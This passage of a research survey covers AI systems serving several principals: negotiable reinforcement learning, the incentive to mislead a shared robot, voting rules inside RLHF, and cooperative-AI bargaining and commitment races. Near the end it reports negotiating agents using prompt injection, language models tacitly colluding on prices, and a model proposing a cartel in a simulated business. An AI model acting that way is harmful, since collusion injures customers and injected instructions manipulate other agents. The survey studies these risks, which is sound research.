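for some fixed weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, which are not negative and add up to 1. With more principals there are more terms.

Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. If the robot gives each person's value a weight of one half, splitting the cake evenly scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. It would give Alice the whole cake only if her weight were above two thirds.

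The theorem does not specify the weights. It also assumes that the principals have the same beliefs about the outcomes of each policy, so that "expected value" means the same thing to both.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) dropped the assumption of shared beliefs and found that fixed weights no longer work. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presented the result again later that year. Both papers illustrate it with the cake. Before anyone has seen the cake, Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. Suppose the robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so they both prefer it to sharing, which is worth 20.

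A robot with fixed weights can't do this, because the color makes no difference to its calculation. It gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below one third, splits it if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice the cake if her weight is above two thirds. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could let the color decide, but Critch and Russell showed that one of the principals would still expect no more than 20.

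To be Pareto optimal, the robot has to judge how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs. It also has to shift weight toward whoever better predicted what it has observed. If principal *j* starts with weight *w*ⱼ, then after *i* observations the weight is proportional to

*w*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ(*o*₁, …, *o*ᵢ | *a*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁),

where *P*ⱼ is the probability that *j*'s beliefs gave to the observations *o*, given the robot's earlier actions *a*.

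Suppose the weights start out equal and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for sharing, so the robot gives her all of it. If Alice had thought red 60% likely and Bob 40%, her weight would have risen only to 0.6 and the robot would have shared the cake, because the bet would have had an expected value of only 18 for each of them, against 20 for sharing.

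The weights change according to Bayes' rule. The proof uses an imaginary coin toss, hidden from the robot, that decides both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose wishes count, with the starting weights as the odds. The best policy for a robot in that position is also Pareto optimal for the real principals. As evidence comes in, the robot learns how the coin probably fell, so one principal's beliefs and wishes gain weight together. Critch remarked that for a person who worked this way, the process might feel like finding the answer to a moral question by observing the world.

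The result requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is a strong assumption. If Bob has seen something Alice has not, his confidence is a reason for her to change her mind, and she might do better to offer him some control over the robot in return for his information.

### The principal who loses the bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that follows the rule and tested it on a grid simulating a frozen lake. The two principals wanted it to reach different goals. Principal 1 believed that every move would succeed, while Principal 2 believed that the agent would slip 20% of the time. In a world without slipping, the agent first headed toward Principal 2's goal, then switched to Principal 1's after eight successful moves. Eight successes had a probability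 of 1 under Principal 1's beliefs and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, under Principal 2's, so the odds had shifted about sixfold in Principal 1's favor. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues worried that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation, so they also estimated how much reward the losing principal expected at each step. They ran 100 simulations from each position, using the world as that principal believed it to be. Principal 2 would have stayed hopeful until the agent changed course, and then expected much less. Principal 1 would have known after one move that it had lost. The simulated principals could not quit, so the experiment illustrates the temptation but does not measure it.

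The temptation matters a great deal for Critch's intended use, which was to let rival nations share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones. Weights can fall quickly. If three observations in a row are each nine times likelier on Alice's beliefs than on Bob's, his weight falls from one half to 1 in 730. A state in Bob's position could withdraw and build its own system. Critch and Russell noted that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The contract could guarantee everyone a minimum, but that would reduce the expected benefit. If neither Alice nor Bob may get less than half a cake, they both go back to expecting 20 instead of 27. To get the full benefit of the bet, they need someone who can hold the loser to it, and rival states usually have no one who can do that.

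### Choosing the starting weights

Somebody also has to choose the starting weights. In the cake example, these choices all lead to Pareto optimal policies:

| Alice's starting weight | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.90 | All to Alice | Shared | 29 | 18 |
| 0.99 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

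Suppose Alice and Bob will share the cake if they can't agree on a policy. Bob then has no reason to accept a starting weight of 0.90 or 0.99 for Alice, since he can get 20 without a deal. Negotiators call this fallback the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Critch put it first on his list of unsolved issues. Fallbacks rule out the most lopsided weights, but they also favor whoever would lose less if talks failed. Choosing among the remaining weights is a question of fairness or bargaining power, which the theorem doesn't address. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair outcome to an efficient one that favors the other side.

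Another reviewer of the same paper thought that principals would want to give the robot an accurate model of the world, which would solve the problem of cheating. But the cake example shows that a principal can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red but tells the robot she is only 50% sure. If the cake is red, she still gets all of it. If it is green, the weights become 0.36 for her and 0.64 for Bob, and the robot shares the cake instead of giving it all to him. Measured by each person's real beliefs, Alice's expectation rises from 27 to 29 and Bob's falls from 27 to 18.

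### Why people would mislead a shared robot

Critch had left honest reporting as an open problem, and researchers at Berkeley took it up in 2020. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game to one robot and any number of humans. The robot tries to maximize some combination of everyone's payoffs, such as the sum, but each human cares only about their own. That December, in a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) explained more fully how to keep people honest.

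In the version they studied most, people first demonstrate what they like, and the robot then acts for all of them. One common learning method in effect matches the average of the demonstrations. For example, two housemates might share a robot that divides its time between cooking and cleaning. One spends 20% of her demonstration cooking. The other wants the robot to cook 50% of the time. If he demonstrates 50%, the robot will cook 35% of the time, but if he demonstrates 80%, it will cook the 50% he wants.

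Fickinger and colleagues found the same thing in a small simulated grid world. The second human did best by being honest when the two humans had similar tastes, but did better with a misleading demonstration when their tastes differed sharply. In December they showed that a program can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so people can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

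A better learning method would not remove the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule without randomness can produce three or more outcomes, and voters may have any preferences, then either one voter always decides the outcome or someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. A demonstration is a kind of vote on what the robot should do, and Fickinger and colleagues showed that the theorem applies when people care much more about the robot's later behavior than about the demonstration itself. Gibbard later proved that most ways of adding randomness do not avoid the problem. Economists often get around such results by charging people for their influence or by assuming that people have only certain kinds of preferences, but neither approach seemed realistic to Fickinger and colleagues for robots that learn from demonstrations.

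Their remedy is to make the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. They call a mechanism *collegial* if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions that lying is costly. A plurality vote with three voters and three options shows how it works. Suppose that your utilities for the options are *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c*, adding up to 1, and that the other two people vote for your second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which a random draw settles, so it is worth 1/3 to you on average. If you vote for your second choice instead, it wins and you get *b*. Lying therefore pays whenever *b* is more than 1/3, which is the case for a third of all possible preferences. Now suppose that voting for an option also gives you its utility immediately. Honesty is now worth *a* + 1/3 and lying is worth 2*b*, so lying pays for only one ninth of possible preferences.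 (The July paper reported a smaller improvement, but the calculation supports the December figure.)

Fickinger and colleagues also stated a general condition. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and people give their own demonstrations more than *M* times as much weight as the robot's behavior, honesty is the best strategy under any rule. When there is only one action to choose, a lie loses a person at least one unit of reward times that weight, while changing the robot's behavior can gain them at most *M*. In a longer task these gains could add up, so the weight would have to be higher. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had it mixing racist comments into its posts. They argued that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for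 whoever writes them.

Even honest demonstrations may not show what would be best for the group. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore proposed that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before, which encourages people to demonstrate their lower-ranked options too. Under this rule, with *n* options, the ratio of the best possible total to the total the robot achieves grows no faster than √(*n* log *n*).

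Collegiality looks least useful for the systems that worried Critch most. The longer a robot acts after it has learned, the less the demonstration matters to people's overall outcomes. If an AI system were going to help run an economy for decades, the benefit of lying to it during training would outweigh almost any loss from doing so.

### Voting rules inside language models

Chatbots made this a practical matter, since many people help train a single model that millions use. Companies commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which human annotators compare pairs of answers and their choices train a reward model like the one Leike and colleagues described. The standard method assumes that the annotators all reflect the same standard, with some noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing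 with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that when annotators really disagree, the method combines their votes in an opaque way, and that developers should choose the rule deliberately. They also asked who should provide the feedback. Developers had mostly recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms and contractors, whereas researchers on citizens' assemblies know how to select people who represent a whole population.

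No rule is perfect. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, a rule that always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options without regard to the others must be a dictatorship. And reasonable rules can disagree, as in this example from Conitzer and colleagues with 23 voters and three options:

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
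|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head contests. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins.

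*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have since learned about the rule RLHF uses to combine people's preferences. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, standard reward training ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, it would favor C. The Borda count tends to reward answers that most people find acceptable and penalize polarizing ones, which can be good for compromise but may also make a model bland. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, so that answers are ranked by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the example, A, B and C would then tie with one win each.

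Another known weakness of the Borda count is that adding near-copies of an option can change the ranking. This matters more for chatbots than for elections, because a language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose we add a reworded copy of B, and annotators who compare the two versions choose at random. Each version of B now scores 35.5 and C scores 35, so B overtakes C although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone still has to define how similar two answers are.

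They report a more surprising failure in realistic reward models, which use the same adjustable parameters to score every answer. Raising one answer's score changes the scores of others, so training can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show how common they are.

Pairwise comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. An even split between two answers might come from people who hardly care or from two camps that care intensely, and one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions. This is probably the most practical finding in the survey, since developers would only have to change how they collect data.

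One alternative to RLHF leaves the cycle in place and picks an answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other mix of answers would win a majority against it on average. In the example, these *maximal lottery* probabilities are 7/11 for B, 3/11 for A and only 1/11 for C, the Borda winner. When each annotator makes a single comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average welfare than this one, and the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad. These results are for idealized annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a warning against naively applying voting theorems to RLHF, partly because the model keeps changing as it trains and is later used in situations unlike those the annotators judged.

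Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn what each user wants, within safety limits that apply to everyone, which would avoid much of the voting. Gârbacea acknowledges that this could trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, but considers the risks manageable. Personalization makes sense for choices that mostly affect the user, such as the tone of a letter, but it doesn't settle who gets the cake. If Alice and Bob each have a model that takes their side, the two models will have to bargain over it.

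## Cooperation and conflict between AI systems as a research subject

Suppose that Alice's model and Bob's model have to divide $100. Each demands a share for its principal. If the demands add up to $100 or less, both principals get what their models asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. To keep the example small, a model can demand only 30, 50 or 70 (Alice's result comes first in each pair):

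| | Bob's model demands 30 | Bob's model demands 50 | Bob's model demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's model demands 30 | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| Alice's model demands 50 | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice's model demands 70 | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The models may miss the seemingly obvious even split if they can commit to a demand, for example by rewriting their own code so that they cannot accept less. If Alice's model commits to 70 and Bob's model sees this in time, the best it can do for Bob is to ask for 30. Bob's model can commit to 70 for the same reason. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, Alice and Bob get nothing.

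This is a *bargaining failure*, in which the parties end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have agreed on. Both models were intent-aligned, since each was trying to get as much as it could for its principal. The high demand was a defensible gamble. Against a rival that will demand either $30 or $70, demanding $30 guarantees $30, while demanding $70 pays off only if the rival demands $30. The high demand is the better bet if the chance of that is above 3/7, or about 43%. In one equilibrium, each model demands $70 with probability 4/7 and $30 otherwise, and neither can gain by changing its odds. The models then clash about a third of the time, and each principal gets only $30 on average.

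### Two agendas from opposite starting points

Two research agendas published in 2020 focused on failures like this. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), published in January, set out a research program for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit mainly concerned with preventing vast suffering in the long-term future. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020), published in December, described a new field of research. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Oxford, and his seven co-authors all worked at DeepMind. Their first draft dates from August 2019, so neither agenda began as a response to the other.

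Clifton was concerned with catastrophic risks from "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wanted to prevent destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas among such systems or the people who controlled them. Social dilemmas include the prisoner's dilemma and similar games in which a player may defect only because they fear the others will not cooperate. Clifton thought the losses from failed bargaining might grow enormously as the parties became more powerful. He also expected AI to change how bargaining works, because software may be able to make binding commitments, alter itself or build successors, and examine how its counterpart works. People with narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways, so his argument does not depend on AI systems having goals of their own.

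Dafoe and colleagues started from the benefits people miss when they fail to cooperate. Their examples range from merging into traffic to preparing for pandemics, where countries would gain from sharing data and pooling supplies but have trouble trusting one another to do so in a crisis. They complained that machine learning researchers had put too much effort into games like chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a rough count based on keywords, about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is unusual. In the great majority of the 144 distinct games with two players, two moves each and strictly ranked outcomes, the players have some interest in common.

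Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished cooperative AI from alignment. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem between a human principal and the machine meant to serve them. Cooperative AI deals mostly with "horizontal" problems between several principals whose preferences all count. It takes the parties' basic preferences as given, which keeps the field well defined but leaves out whether a system's preferences deserve to be satisfied.

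In May 2021 Dafoe and five others made the case to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. By then the two groups were starting to work together. Clifton and Dafoe were both co-authors on a 2021 bargaining experiment, and Clifton, Hughes, Leibo and Larson later co-authored *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

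### Four capacities for cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues organized their field around four things that help parties cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrated each with a small game and with self-driving cars.

*Understanding* means properly taking into account the effects of one's actions and how others will behave, which often requires knowing what they want and believe. A self-driving car, for example, needs to detect that a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone may not have seen it. In the matching game, two researchers each choose one of two problems to work on. One wants a collaborator and doesn't mind which problem they choose, while the other strongly prefers problem C. With the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues chose, the flexible researcher should pick C only if she is more than about 52% sure that her colleague will. If she doesn't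 know his preference, she may pick the other problem, leaving both worse off.

In the *Stag Hunt*, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt a stag, a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, and anyone who hunts hares gets 0. Even a hunter who knows these payoffs gains from hunting the stag only if he is at least 55% sure that the other will too. *Communication* solves the problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag, so the first has no reason to lie. Messages also have to arrive in time. Dafoe and colleagues recalled that diplomatic messages during the Cuban Missile Crisis could take more than 12 hours to process, which led Moscow and Washington to set up a hotline.

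Talk works less well when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Either can announce that they will drive straight on, but the other may pretend not to hear. *Commitment* is the ability to make a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel makes the threat believable, because they can no longer swerve. Commitments can also depend on what the other party does. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Dafoe and colleagues, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the victim loses 0.5. If one player can bind herself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so the dilemma disappears. On the road, a car may let another cut across its lane if the second car can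 commit to moving on rather than staying there.

The last capacity, *institutions*, belongs to groups more than to individuals. Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what people can expect from each other, such as driving on one side of the road or paying a congestion charge. One simple institution is an arrangement that makes the same parties meet again. Suppose the two prisoners play repeatedly and one defection ends their cooperation for good. A defector gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperating is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one third. Dafoe and colleagues reported a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is harder, and more important, than playing well within them.

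### Why commitment is dangerous

Commitment is also central to Clifton's agenda, where it is as much a danger as a remedy. In his main example, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If nobody makes a threat, both get 0.

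If neither side can commit, the threat should fail. Once the target has refused, the threatener would only lose 2 by carrying out the threat, so a rational threatener backs down, and a target who expects this will refuse. But if the threatener can commit to carrying out the threat, the target must choose between losing 5 by giving in and losing 10 by refusing, so it gives in. If the target commits first to never giving in, the threat is pointless. Whoever commits first has the advantage, but if both commit without knowing that the other has, they get the worst outcome in the game.

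Clifton took the theory of why cooperation fails from Fearon, who had asked in 1995 why rational states would fight a war that harms both of them. Fearon's three explanations were that states cannot commit to a peace settlement, that each has reasons to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength, and that some prizes cannot be divided. The last is the least troublesome, because a lottery can divide the chances of winning. Suppose that two countries both value a territory at 100, that one has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and that fighting would do 20 worth of damage to each. They can expect 40 and 20 from a war. A lottery with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both should prefer it, provided that they agree on the odds and the loser can't start the war anyway.

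Peace is harder to guarantee when countries can keep their strength secret, because a settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is as strong as it could be. If two countries are dividing something worth 100, and either might privately expect an 80% chance of winning a war over it, each has to receive at least 80 minus its losses from fighting. Both shares fit within 100 only if each country would lose at least 30 by fighting. War is therefore harder to prevent when each side would lose less by fighting, which is a concern if AI makes attacks cheaper.

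AI may also make honesty and promises easier to check. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, since any change makes the other program defect. Human negotiators cannot offer this kind of proof. But two such programs with trivially different code will defect against each other. Clifton also noted that two robots may inspect each other's code and still not know whether the code controls the arm that presses the button. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) later argued that AI agents differ enough from the agents of traditional game theory to need their own research agenda.

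### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, every party has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) gave the best-known account of where this could lead. It describes agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, not about who started a quarrel. Kokotajlo called them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

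"First" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other and make up their minds, not necessarily to clock time. An agent that can predict another's reasoning can be influenced by a commitment the other has not yet made. Each agent would benefit if both thought longer before committing, but each is tempted to commit early, while it still knows little.

In Kokotajlo's most worrying example, two AI systems decide to resist and punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands, but they have adopted different theories of what is reasonable. They could easily end up in conflict even though neither is a bully. Suppose that they have to share 100 hours on a supercomputer and get nothing if they don't agree. One could use all 100 hours and the other at most 50. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximizes the product of the two gains, which gives each system 50 hours. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky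 solution* divides the gains in proportion to the most each system could hope for, here 100 to 50, so they get about 67 and 33. Both rules follow from sensible-looking principles. If each system has committed to the rule that favors it, they demand a total of 117 hours, and each punishes the other as the aggressor.

Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" and did not say that disaster was the default. *The Commitment Races problem* responds to the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. It argues that people cannot easily make themselves carry out a ruinous threat, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Such a system might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. This is plausible, but it assumes that other parties can verify the change, which is difficult. If nobody believes the commitment, the system gains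 no advantage from it and may still be bound by it.

### Ways to bargain peacefully

Clifton looked for bargaining strategies that avoid destructive conflict and that rational agents would prefer to the alternatives. One is to make commitments conditional. In the $100 example, each model could commit to demanding $70 unless the other agrees to an even split. If both do this, each principal gets $50, more than the $30 they can expect from the gamble. Neither model is left defenseless, because each still demands $70 from a rival that refuses the even split.

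Choosing the split is difficult because any division that gives both principals more than $30 is better for both than the gamble. A model could therefore offer 60–40 in its own favor with the same justification. If the two models commit to different splits, the commitments do not resolve the conflict. Clifton acknowledged that the scheme fails if the parties use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. He suggested committing to a procedure, such as taking turns to make offers, instead of to a single split. The parties would still have to bargain over the procedure, though that may be easier than agreeing on a split.

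Another proposal, which Clifton took from Tobias Baumann's work of 2017 and 2018, aims to reduce the harm done when bargaining fails. An agent adopts a *surrogate goal*, something it does not really value but treats as valuable when someone threatens it. For example, a system might treat the deletion of a worthless picture as seriously as an attack on its owner's hospital. In Clifton's version of the threat game, the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, slightly less than the 2 it loses by attacking the real target, so it prefers to threaten the surrogate. The agent gives in as often as before, so the threatener loses nothing by the change. But if bargaining fails and the threat is carried out, the agent's real loss is 0 instead of 10.

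A surrogate goal helps even when the parties never learn to bargain well. But it does nothing to discourage threats, and it works only if the threatener believes that the agent will treat the surrogate as if it mattered. Clifton also raised the problem that an agent might adopt another surrogate to protect the first one, then another, each a little easier to threaten. Nobody had a method for training such goals into an AI system. The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept working on the idea, and in April 2026 it published a research agenda on a generalization called *safe Pareto improvements*.

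### Learning agents in small worlds

Real systems have to learn how to cooperate, whereas the arguments so far assume that the players know what game they are in and can choose to cooperate. The experiments that both agendas build on come from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind built two simple video games for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In *Gathering*, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey animal. If both are nearby when one catches it, each gets a larger reward than a lone wolf would. Each agent had its own small neural network and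 treated the other player as part of the environment.

In Gathering, the agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but became aggressive when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. In Wolfpack, the agents hunted together more often when the bonus for it was larger. They cooperated either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by finding the prey and waiting for the other wolf. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, and pack hunters with lone wolves, and recorded the scores. Both games produced payoffs like those of a prisoner's dilemma.

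Gathering and Wolfpack therefore look alike in a payoff table, but agents with larger neural networks fired at rivals more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation was that larger networks helped agents learn whichever behavior was harder, whether or not it was cooperative. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, coordinating a hunt is harder to learn than hunting alone.

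Agents that cared more about the future also defected more in both games. The opposite happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a long future makes cooperation worthwhile. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later, and the agents had no concept of a partner who might reciprocate. The results come from tiny networks and two-player games, so they provide little evidence about how often advanced systems would fight. But they are evidence against any simple rule that more capable or more patient agents are more cooperative.

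Agents that train together can also get so used to each other's habits that they fail with other agents. DeepMind built a set of tests called Melting Pot to measure this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), each test combines a *substrate*, which is the map and its physical rules, with a *background population* of agents that the tested agents have never met. The tested agents may practice on the map beforehand but cannot learn during the test. Games have two to sixteen players, most often about eight. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) updated the protocol, and *marl-jax* (2023), which presents software for training such agents, reports that the enlarged set has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios.

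This is closer to the situation Clifton and Dafoe had in mind, in which companies build their systems separately and the systems first interact in use. But Melting Pot scores the tested agents by their average reward, and in some scenarios they can do well by taking advantage of the strangers, so a high score does not necessarily indicate good behavior.

### Different ideas of a fair split

Most of these experiments used games with one obvious way to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, with Clifton and Dafoe among them, tested what happens when there are several. In their simplest game, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

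| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three rules that treat the players impartially lead to different choices. Someone who wants the largest total should choose Bach, which is worth 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Someone who wants to help the worse-off player should choose Stravinsky, which gives that player 2 instead of 1. Someone who follows Nash and maximizes the product of the gains should toss a coin, since the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, while either concert gives only 4.

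Stastny and colleagues trained agents on four games with learning methods that were known to produce cooperation. Two were ordinary social dilemmas. The other two were the repeated concert game and a grid world in which red and blue players collect coins, together or alone, and cooperation benefits one player more than the other. They then compared agents that trained together with agents that trained separately.

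In the ordinary dilemmas, separately trained agents usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same idea of fairness and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents in the coin game also mistook the other agent's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it, much like the two systems in Kokotajlo's story that only want to resist bullying.

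As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a list of acceptable rules instead of a single one. If its partner seems to be following another fair rule, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behavior that fits no rule it recognizes. This greatly improved cooperation, and in the concert game coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no rule in common.

But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If the first player accepts either rule and the second insists on Stravinsky, both end up at Stravinsky, and the first player gets 2 instead of 4. Since 2 is still better than 0, it makes sense to be flexible with a stubborn partner, but it also makes sense to be stubborn with a flexible one. The companies that train the agents are therefore playing another game of Chicken when they choose how flexible to make them. Stastny and colleagues described the trade-off as fundamental.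 The problem they studied was easier than it would be in practice, since each agent knew the other's rewards and had only a short list of rules to consider.

### Experiments with language models

Several experiments suggest that language models don't easily solve problems of cooperation, even though they can talk to each other and their training text includes a great deal about trade, fairness and game theory. In "Playing repeated games with large language models", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had models play many rounds of simple two-player games. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but after a single defection by its partner, it defected for the rest of the game. In a game where both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one, it kept choosing its own favorite even when its partner was taking turns.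 It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's next move before choosing its own.

Models of similar ability can also differ widely in how well they cooperate. In December 2024, Aron Vallinder and Dafoe's co-author Edward Hughes reported an experiment with groups of 12 agents. Agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. The more successful half of each group survived, and new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. Over the generations, groups run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew much richer through generosity, while groups run by GPT-4o did not. Each group used a single model, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a generous model met a stingy one.

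Bargaining skill and a willingness to reach agreement do not always go together. In a 2025 study led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT, people from many countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Some contestants had their agents use prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the model that reads it. Human negotiators have no real equivalent, and the tactic suggests that better communication between models could also expose them to new kinds of attack.

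Language models can easily collude on prices. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models", first released in 2024, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms. Nobody told the models to collude and they could not message each other, but they soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how high the prices went, and the plans the models wrote for themselves included avoiding price wars.

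A more open-ended test came in February 2026 from Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending machine businesses. When several models competed and could email one another, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that they all charge the same prices, and its rivals did so. The instructions had told the models to do whatever it took to make money, so the test is a poor guide to their default behavior, but it does show that they could organize a cartel without any help. Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in all these experiments, and the results on wording are a reason not to treat any of the behavior they found as a fixed trait of language models.

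### Collusion, coercion and exclusion

The price-fixing experiments are a serious problem for anyone who wants AI systems to cooperate better, because the sellers cooperated very well and their customers paid higher prices as a result. Dafoe and colleagues had raised this objection themselves. Criminals can use better ways of building trust just as honest traders can, and a more united country may be a greater danger to its neighbors. Many useful forms of competition also depend on preventing cooperation, for instance between bidders in an auction or students in an exam.

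The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. An agent that understands what others want can find their weak points. It has to learn how deception works to know when to trust a message, and if it can make credible promises, it can also make credible threats. One can't simply remove the capacity for coercion, because much human cooperation depends on punishment. A contract, for example, works because each party accepts that a court can penalize it for breaking the agreement.

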